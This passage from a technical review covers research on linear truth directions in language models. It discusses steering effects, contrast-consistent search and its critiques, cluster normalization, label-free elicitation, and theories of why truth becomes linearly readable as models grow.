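The smallest model was the easiest to steer, but a Qwen model of nearly the same size was an exception. The Qwen model's best steering strength was usually 50, the highest in the results for any model, so stronger steering might have switched more of its answers.

### Judging statements and answering questions

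In Marks and Tegmark's test and the cone study, the model judges whether a finished statement is true. Truth directions have much weaker effects when the model has to supply the fact itself. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction, which classifies statements from every domain well, lowered the logarithm by 0.07.

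They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction could be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. They also note that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which may explain the harm on purely factual questions. The specific directions helped most where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and did almost nothing where it favoured the wrong one.

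Other studies of question answering also found modest effects. In *The Confidence Manifold*, reversing the push along a correctness direction changed Qwen2-7B's results by 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect. In five more instruct models, the correctness direction had an effect at least 4 points larger than the controls. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a null result. Only 10 of 30 answers changed at any of the six strengths tested, and one of those changed at all six, whichever way the push went.

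Sadeghi and Becker found that steering can make models decline to answer more often without making them more accurate. Steering three models towards "unknown" raised the rate at which they declined by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they repeated the same wrong answer. Steering rarely produced the correct answer, even on questions that the model sometimes got right.

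Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the answer in sentences such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and measured whether the correct next word gained or lost more probability than a random one. Their "NIE" stands for normalized *interaction* effect, which is a different quantity. With the stronger of two shifts, it was 0.155 for the mass-mean direction, compared with 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues and 0.439 for their own probe, which learns from every token in a statement.

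Differences between the two tests may explain why this ranking seems to contradict Marks and Tegmark's. Before the word "Latvia", the sentence does not yet make a complete claim that could be true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also set the strength of each push by the spread of the probe's scores rather than by the push's side effects, so the mass-mean push may have been weaker. Their measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct words less likely could also score well.

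Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moved the activation of a premise along a truth direction and checked where a related later sentence then fell along it. They concluded that such directions help carry information from one sentence to the next. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, changed the verdicts of the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using truth directions from the base versions. These models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, therefore seem to have a usable truth direction before chat training.

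## Finding the truth direction without labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from statements that people had labelled true or false. These labels can include people's mistakes, and if a training set marks a common misconception as true, the best-fitting probe will track what people believe. Labels are also unavailable for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Burns and colleagues searched for the truth direction using a logical property of truth instead of labeled examples. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they expected few other features inside a language model to satisfy this rule. If they were right, a direction that satisfies it is probably the truth direction. But if many features do, the method will find the most prominent one, and a larger model will help only if truth gains prominence faster than the other features.

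### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

The method adds "Yes" and "No" separately to each yes/no question to make contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one answer in each pair is right, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.

The two versions also differ in their last word, and a probe could simply learn to detect "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the two groups separately. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No":

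φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

They also rescale the activations, but this matters less. A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b).

In an invented example with b = 0, the "Yes" versions' scores along θ average 6 and the "No" versions' scores average −4.

| Question | Answer | Raw score | Normalized score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
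| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 8.2 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Are cats mammals? | No | −5.4 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Are cats reptiles? | Yes | 4.1 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

On the raw scores, the probe would favour "Yes" for both questions. After normalization it favours "Yes" for the first and "No" for the second.

Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

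L(consistency) = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L(confidence) = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. For the mammal pair, it is (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.20² = 0.04, so the total is 0.05. Both losses are needed because a useless probe can minimize either one alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that always outputs 0 has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

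To answer a question, the method averages the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = ½(0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85.

A value above 0.5 should mean "Yes", but the losses can't guarantee this because both formulas give the same result when the two probabilities are swapped. A probe that gives 0.20 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No" also has a loss of 0.05, even though it classifies cats as non-mammals. The method therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true.

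Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the two groups as true and false and reported the better score, which uses labels and ensures an accuracy of at least 50%. They also described a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is then the false one. This method requires a model that can judge conjunctions, and they proposed it only in principle.

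### The results from 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Several of the datasets contain questions about a given text rather than the world, such as whether a film review is positive or which topic a news story covers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The researchers calibrated the models' own answers by shifting the threshold until each model gave both answers equally often.

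| Model | Own answers | Contrast-consistent search | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 (11 billion) | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because T0 was trained on nine of the ten datasets. The new method beat the models' own answers by 4 percentage points but scored 12.5 points lower than a probe trained with labels. The table can't isolate the effect of size because the models also differ in architecture and training.

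Another experiment suggested that the method could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the absurd answers had little effect on most of the other models. Correct answers in the same place also had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the added text may have confused it rather than prompted it to give false answers.

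### The pairs matter more than the losses

A much simpler method does nearly as well on the same pairs. Burns and colleagues subtracted one normalized activation from the other in each pair, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. PCA ignores the consistency rule, and its mean accuracy was 70.1%, 1.1 points lower than that of the method that uses the rule.

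Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed why. The averaged estimate exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which happens when

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0.

The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations. Whatever the two versions share cancels out, and much of what remains is about which answer is right.

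Across three models and five datasets, Fry and colleagues found that random directions averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for contrast-consistent search and 87% for probes trained with labels. Part of that 64% comes from choosing whichever sign of each direction gives higher accuracy. For GPT-Neo, which generates text from left to right like the Llama models, contrast-consistent search scored 55.1% and random directions scored 56.0%.

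They also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. UnifiedQA has two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. On yes/no questions about a passage, the probe on the encoder gave more confident outputs than the probe on the decoder, but it was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder.

### Arbitrary features can satisfy the losses

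Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency rule doesn't single out truth. Let h(q) be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever h is. For example, if h is 1 for questions that mention cats, the probe outputs "Yes" to both questions in the earlier table and so classifies cats as reptiles.

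Their second theorem starts from any trained probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the two disagree, replace both probabilities in the pair with one minus their value, so that 0.90 and 0.20 become 0.10 and 0.80. This reverses the answer and leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with a symmetric version,

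min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²,

which is 0.01 in both cases. Every set of answers is then available at the same loss.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can implement them, which requires a suitable direction in the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the method finds in practice.

### Distracting words and other people's opinions

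The largest model Farquhar and colleagues tested was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Contrast-consistent search, PCA and a clustering method then classified the reviews' sentiment with 50% accuracy, which is chance. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The researchers ran contrast-consistent search from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels could still classify the sentiment, so the activations did contain it.

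In a more realistic version, the prompt describes Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gives her opinion of the review. The researchers chose the opinion at random. The label-free methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. But they may not have found a representation of her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same result would follow if the probe only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the appended answer.

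A third experiment rules out this matching of words. Three worked examples show Alice naming the topic of a text. She names it correctly unless it is a company, in which case she answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The final text has no answer from Alice. When that text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering remained accurate on both kinds of text.

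The distractions didn't always mislead the methods. When the task was to name a text's topic, PCA and clustering mostly found the right answers in Chinchilla despite "Banana" and "Shed". T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model further trained on instructions, was also less affected than T5. One mention of Alice's opinion misled the methods on T5 and Chinchilla, but it took several to mislead them on T5-FLAN-XXL. In these experiments, instruction training made a clearer difference than size.

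### Normalizing within clusters

It may seem odd that "Banana" can mislead the method at all. The word appears in both versions of a pair, so it should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. Let t be +1 for the right version and −1 for the wrong one. Let a be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A simplified activation is then

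x = t·g + a·u + a·w·v + (everything the two versions share).

Normalization removes u, because a is the same throughout each group. It leaves v, because w varies within the group. The difference between the two versions becomes

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2(t⁺·g + w·v),

where t⁺ is the value of t for the "positive" version. One direction gives the right answer and the other gives the added word. If they are perpendicular, PCA chooses whichever is longer, and Laurito and colleagues show that the losses of contrast-consistent search also favour directions with large differences.

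To fix this, they find the groups that the distracting feature creates and normalize each one separately. They first average the two activations in each pair. In the formula, this cancels the terms with t or a and leaves what the two versions share, including the added word. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. Within the "Banana" cluster, w is always +1, so a·w·v equals a·v, and normalization removes it just as it removes u.

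The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Within clusters | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalization recovers much of the loss but falls short of a probe trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and couldn't reproduce the result about Alice and companies on any of the three models they tried. These findings make the original objection less damaging in practice, though the theorems still hold.

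Cluster normalization doesn't help when the prompt changes what the model treats as true. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge everyday claims, with and without an introduction about a careful professor who avoids common myths. The introduction raised PCA's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.79, whether or not they applied cluster normalization. Logistic regression, which uses labels, scored 0.81 with and without the introduction. The activations therefore held about as much linear information about the right answers in both cases, but the introduction made that information easier to find without labels.

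### Two expectations about size

If label-free methods find the most prominent feature that obeys the rule, they could work better or worse on larger models. Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that truth becomes more prominent with size, which should help. But Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many different people, such as political groups, believers in various superstitions and individual famous people, because this is useful for predicting text. Each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily exclude them. Burns has argued that there would be few enough of these features to list and check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt this.

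In a case where truth is the weaker feature, Vicidomini mixed affirmative pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", with negated ones and found the direction of largest difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive truth direction h, which reverses under negation, and only 0.157 with the general truth direction g.

The earlier two-direction account predicts this. The differences are ±2(g + h) in affirmative pairs and ±2(g − h) in negated ones. With equal numbers of each, the sum of squared differences along a unit vector v is proportional to

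(v·(g + h))² + (v·(g − h))² = 2[(v·g)² + (v·h)²].

If g and h are perpendicular, the maximum lies entirely along the longer of the two. In this model h was about 1.6 times as long as g, so the axis followed h.

The formula also suggests that the axis should switch abruptly as models improve, because the method finds whichever of g and h is longer, even when the difference is small. The earlier results on negation suggest that g becomes longer than h in more capable Llama models, so a label-free axis fitted to mixed pairs should move from h to g in those models. Vicidomini ran the test only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so this prediction is untested. The choice of layer could cause the same switch within a single model.

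Vicidomini's method is label-free only in a limited sense. It squares the differences, so it doesn't use information about which statement in a pair is true. Like contrast-consistent search, it also doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to truth. But whoever writes a pair of statements using "star" and "planet" has to know that one of them is right, whereas appending "Yes" and "No" to a question doesn't require this knowledge.

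### Contrast-consistent search on Llama 2

When Marks and Tegmark applied contrast-consistent search to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, they paired statements about cities with their negations. Negating a statement reverses its truth but keeps the association between city and country. A probe that tracked only this association would give both statements the same score, which the losses would penalise. This pairing excludes h at every model size, whereas Vicidomini's mixed pairs do not. Marks and Tegmark also paired "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements, keeping the numbers in the same order.

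With these pairs, labels made little difference. In the earlier transfer results, contrast-consistent search beat the labelled mass-mean probes in the smallest model and matched both labelled methods in the two larger ones. Transfer therefore improves with size even without labels. The direction found without labels also affected the 70-billion-parameter model's answers more than the 13-billion-parameter model's, as did the logistic-regression direction.

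These conditions are favourable because the statements come from fixed templates without opinions or random words, so few features other than truth could satisfy the losses. An experiment with Alice's opinion at all three sizes of Llama 2 would show whether those other features also become stronger as models grow. We can't tell this from Farquhar and colleagues' results, because Chinchilla and T5 differ in architecture and training as well as size.

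### Polarity-aware probing

The broadest comparison of sizes uses harmful and harmless claims instead of true and false ones. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied contrast-consistent search to every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Some of the statement pairs differ by the word "not". Others pair a stereotype with a differently worded harmless claim, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The researchers appended "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gives four probabilities per pair. The table shows how many layers reached each level of accuracy in separating harmful from harmless statements.

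| Models | Layers with accuracy of at least 0.625 | Layers with accuracy of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |

The difference is large, but architecture and training could account for much of it. The smaller models include GPT-2 and several that process text in both directions, while the larger ones are all Llama 3 and Gemma models.

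Sadiekh and colleagues also measured how often a probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair. If s and r are the harmless and harmful statements, their contradiction index is

CI = p(s, Yes)·p(r, Yes) + p(s, No)·p(r, No).

If the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.92 after the harmless statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, with complementary values for "No", the index is about 0.20. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the probe accepts both statements and the index is about 0.77. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have an index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median index for layers with at least 0.75 accuracy was 0.41, so even the successful probes apparently separated the statements by fairly small margins.

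As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while the index differed by only 0.07 between the two ways of wording the pairs. The probes were therefore responding to more than the position of an extra word. But a model may represent a claim as offensive without representing it as false, so the study provides only indirect evidence about truth.

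### Labels from a model's own outputs

Activations aren't the only source of label-free answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. They called the method internal coherence maximization. It scores a set of labelled examples D by

U(D) = α·Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D),

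where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three, the sum of the logarithms is −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.77. Labelling every example "true" would also be highly predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions such as two different answers to the same question that are both marked true.

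The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and fixes any contradictions, changing earlier labels if necessary. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps changes that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, Wen and colleagues train the model on the resulting labels.

On TruthfulQA, this method worked moderately worse than training on the correct labels in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and about as well in a 70-billion-parameter one. This is the most direct evidence that label-free methods catch up with training on labels as models grow. However, it comes from only two model sizes, and the gap may have closed because larger models learn better from examples in the prompt, not because truth is more prominent in them. When the task was checking solutions to school mathematics problems,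 the method matched training on correct labels even in the smaller model.

The method can be more accurate than human labelers. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five human annotators identified the man's post with about 60% accuracy. The method reached 80%, the same accuracy as a model trained on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

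The same paper also tests the method on a task designed to make it fail. The researchers defined poems that mention the sun as better than poems that don't, but asked the 70-billion-parameter model only which of two poems is better. The method did no better than random guessing, although the rule is easy to apply once stated. Like a probe that picks up "Banana", the search finds whatever distinction is most natural to the model. On TruthfulQA that distinction agreed with the benchmark's labels, but on questions that people cannot check, it could equally be between what most people would and wouldn't say.

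## Why larger models might encode truth more linearly

A larger model might compute more abstract features than a small one, learn more facts from the same text, or have more room to keep its features apart. It has often also been trained on more text. Each of these could make truth easier to read with a linear probe, but they lead to different predictions about which models the probe should work well on.

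### More abstract features

Marks and Tegmark suggest that language models represent more general properties as they get larger. On this view, small models mostly represent surface features, such as the presence of a particular word. Larger ones represent intermediate properties, such as close association or accurate factual recall, and the largest represent something like truth. Marks and Tegmark suspect that a similar progression occurs from layer to layer within a single model, since each layer can build on what earlier layers computed.

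If so, the stages should come in the same order in every model. In both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements start out opposed and align in later layers, which fits this prediction. Poulis and colleagues also compared the directions at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For simple factual statements, the direction changed sharply in the middle layers and then stayed similar through the late ones. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, it stabilized much less. The model seems to form a stable feature for simple facts, but not for claims that take several steps to check.

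Small models should also stop at an earlier stage, but the evidence for this is weaker. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already has a truth direction that also works on negated statements, at least for statements about cities. The extra layers of larger models also seem to do little for simple facts. In Vicidomini's measurements, truth was easiest to read after block 13 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, block 16 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and block 17 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Most of the added layers therefore come after the point where truth is easiest to read. The same is true of Llama 3.2, but not of Granite.

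The hypothesis describes a sequence, but it doesn't explain why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth at all.

### Why tracking truth helps prediction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that models encode truth because detecting a falsehood helps them predict what comes next. People who write one false statement are more likely to write another. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after "the moon landing was a hoax".

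One study investigates this with an artificial language. Each text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects (such as "France") and y and y′ are attributes (such as "Paris"). Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random. No token marks which kind of text it is, so the model can distinguish the two kinds only by comparing y with what it has memorised about x.

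Suppose that a model has memorised every fact but ignores whether the first statement was true. It should then give the correct second attribute a probability of

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A,

where A is the number of attributes. A model that does track truth can be certain after a true statement and spread its bets after a false one. With many attributes, this lowers its average prediction loss on y′ by

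H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The benefit is 1 bit when half the texts are true, 0.081 bits when 99% are, and 0.011 bits when 99.9% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. The annotators marked about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random. But these labels concern events rather than claims. "The talks did not take place" is a true sentence about an event that did not happen, so the result is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster.

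### How the toy model computes truth

The simplest version of the model has one layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. After training, the subject "France" adds the attribute it predicts, "Paris", and subtracts itself. The attribute "Paris" does the reverse: it adds its subject, "France", and subtracts itself. For a true statement the contributions cancel:

(−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0.

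For "France, Rome" nothing cancels:

(−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome).

This makes the activation longer for false statements, but no linear probe can yet separate them. Before any rescaling, the activation v is a sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so

v(France, Paris) + v(Italy, Rome) = v(France, Rome) + v(Italy, Paris).

Whatever weights a probe uses, the two true statements have the same total score as the two false ones, so no threshold can have both true statements above it and both false ones below it.

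Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, removes this obstacle. Suppose that all the contributions have length 1. The activation over the attribute also contains two parts that don't cancel, one for the attribute itself and one for its position in the text. Because the layer averages over two tokens, it halves the contributions above. The activation then has length √2 for a true statement and √(2 + 4/4) = √3 for a false one. The position part has length 1 in both cases before normalization, but 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones afterward. A probe that uses only this part, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every statement correctly.

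The same rescaling improves the next prediction. It magnifies shorter activations more, so after a true statement the model becomes more confident in the attribute it has memorised for the next subject. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the model, three large training steps are enough to produce this pattern of contributions.

### Two phases of learning

When the researchers trained every part of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, learning had two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute almost regardless of context. A linear truth signal emerged abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, at about the same time as the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. Probes on this model performed at chance before the normalization step and succeeded after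 it, as the theory predicts.

Raising ρ delayed the second phase but didn't prevent it, even at 0.999. When every training text was true, the signal never appeared. Small transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers, trained on English sentences from CounterFact, went through the same two phases.

The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on ordinary text. The entropy gap in the table measures how much more uncertain the model is about the next word after false statements than after true ones.

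| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Truth becomes readable while the model is still learning facts, so the phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to the steady supply of new facts in real text. They also found no sign that layer normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model's explanation may still apply, because the toy model relies on normalization only for lack of another suitable nonlinear step to compare subject and attribute. Pythia also has multilayer perceptrons, which could make that comparison.

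Other results support parts of the theory. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations raised the probability after false sentences, so the truth direction seems to carry some of the effect of context. In all 14 of Vicidomini's models, at the block where truth was most readable, it was easier to read from the attention output than from the multilayer perceptron output. This fits a mechanism in which attention brings subject and attribute together, although attention might only be copying a result that earlier layers computed at another token.

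### What the theory predicts about size

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width of their one-layer model and the number of facts it had to memorise. A linear truth signal appeared in every combination except some where the activations had only 32 dimensions. The theory therefore predicts a minimum size for the signal to appear, well below that of any Pythia or Llama model, rather than steady improvement with size.

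Size could still matter indirectly. A model can't identify "France, Rome" as wrong until it has learned the right answer, so if larger models learn facts sooner, they should also develop a truth direction sooner. The Pythia results can't be used to test this because they come from a single model size. The theory also doesn't explain why truth directions transfer better between topics in larger models. The experiments on English sentences used one relation at a time, such as where people work, and transfer between relations was left for later work.

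A more surprising prediction is that cleaner training text should make the truth direction appear later, because a model gains less from tracking false statements when they are rarer. If newer models learned from cleaner text and still encode truth better, something else must compensate, such as the larger amount of text.

### Consistent errors

Wrong attributes in the toy language are random, so the correct one is always the most common for its subject. Real misconceptions often repeat the same wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how this affects what models learn, by training transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that came with correct and incorrect solutions equally often. The measure is

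share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data has a share of 50%. Comparing the correct solution with one wrong one would be misleading. If a model gave the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong ones 0.05, the correct one would win every comparison, even though the model had no overall preference for it.

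| Errors in the training data | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

Increasing model size sevenfold barely changed the share, but changing the kind of error moved it from one side of 50% to the other. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one used in training, so a share below 50% doesn't mean that the model preferred the wrong answer. The low share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic. Consistency also isn't the only factor, because one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution still left the correct answer with a small advantage in an 86-million-parameter model.

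Krestnikov studied small models and measured their outputs rather than their activations. Still, the results make it doubtful that size alone would let a model distinguish a widespread, consistent misconception from the truth. A linear probe might separate true statements from false ones very cleanly in a large model but classify such a misconception as true.

### Frequency thresholds for linear relations

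Whether a model stores a fact in a linear form depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which connects Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let s be the activation over the subject in a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the object. The relation is linear if a single matrix W and vector b give

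o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly all its subjects. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They then tested whether they could use W to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model predicted another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. They call the success rate of such edits "causality".

Across 24 relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The table shows how many times, on average, a relation's subject–object pairs had to appear together before its mean causality exceeded 0.9.

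| Model | Joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The two OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data, so the researchers could count appearances up to each of eight points in training. Relations that had passed the threshold were almost always linear, even at the earliest point, after 41 billion tokens. How often a fact has appeared in the training data therefore seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

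Linear relations usually go together with accurate recall. In the finished OLMo models, causality and accuracy (measured with five examples in the prompt) differed by 11 percentage points on average. The linear form sometimes developed before accurate recall. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%. A model can evidently also recall facts without storing them in this linear form. OLMo-7B names the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but causality is only 44% for this relation, whose subjects and objects appear together about 21 times on average.

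The larger OLMo model needs fewer than half as many appearances as the smaller one. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B and needs the fewest. GPT-J learned from a different, much smaller collection of text, in which 1,000 appearances make up a larger share of the total. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

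These thresholds apply to maps from subjects to objects, not to truth directions. They are relevant to truth if models determine whether a statement is true by comparing its object with the one they would have predicted, as in the toy model. The comparison should then be easier when the prediction is simple and reliable.

If the thresholds are accurate, they allow a rough comparison of the effects of model size and training data. Going from 1 to 7 billion parameters lowers the number of appearances needed for a relation to be linear by a factor of 2.2. Training on 2.2 times as much text of the same kind would make the same relations linear, because the number of appearances would rise by that factor. Llama 3 was trained on 7.5 times as much text as Llama 2, so by this estimate its 8-billion-parameter model should have more linear relations than a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

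### More room in wider activations

Research on superposition offers a reason why size might lower the threshold. In superposition, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied this in a toy model. Narrow models represented only some of the features, and as width increased, models gradually represented them all. Frequent features took up more space than rare ones. Greater width should therefore help most with rare facts, where small models have the most room to improve.

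A simple calculation shows how overlap could blur truth. Suppose that truth moves an activation of m numbers by one unit between false and true, and that n other features, each of length 1, point in random directions. Their combined effect along the truth direction has a standard deviation of about √(n/m), so scoring statements along it gives

AUROC = Φ(√(m/2n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 100, the AUROC is 0.95 for activations of 512 numbers, the width of the smallest Pythia model. For 5,120 numbers, the width of the largest, it is almost exactly 1. The gain shrinks if the wider model has more features active at once.

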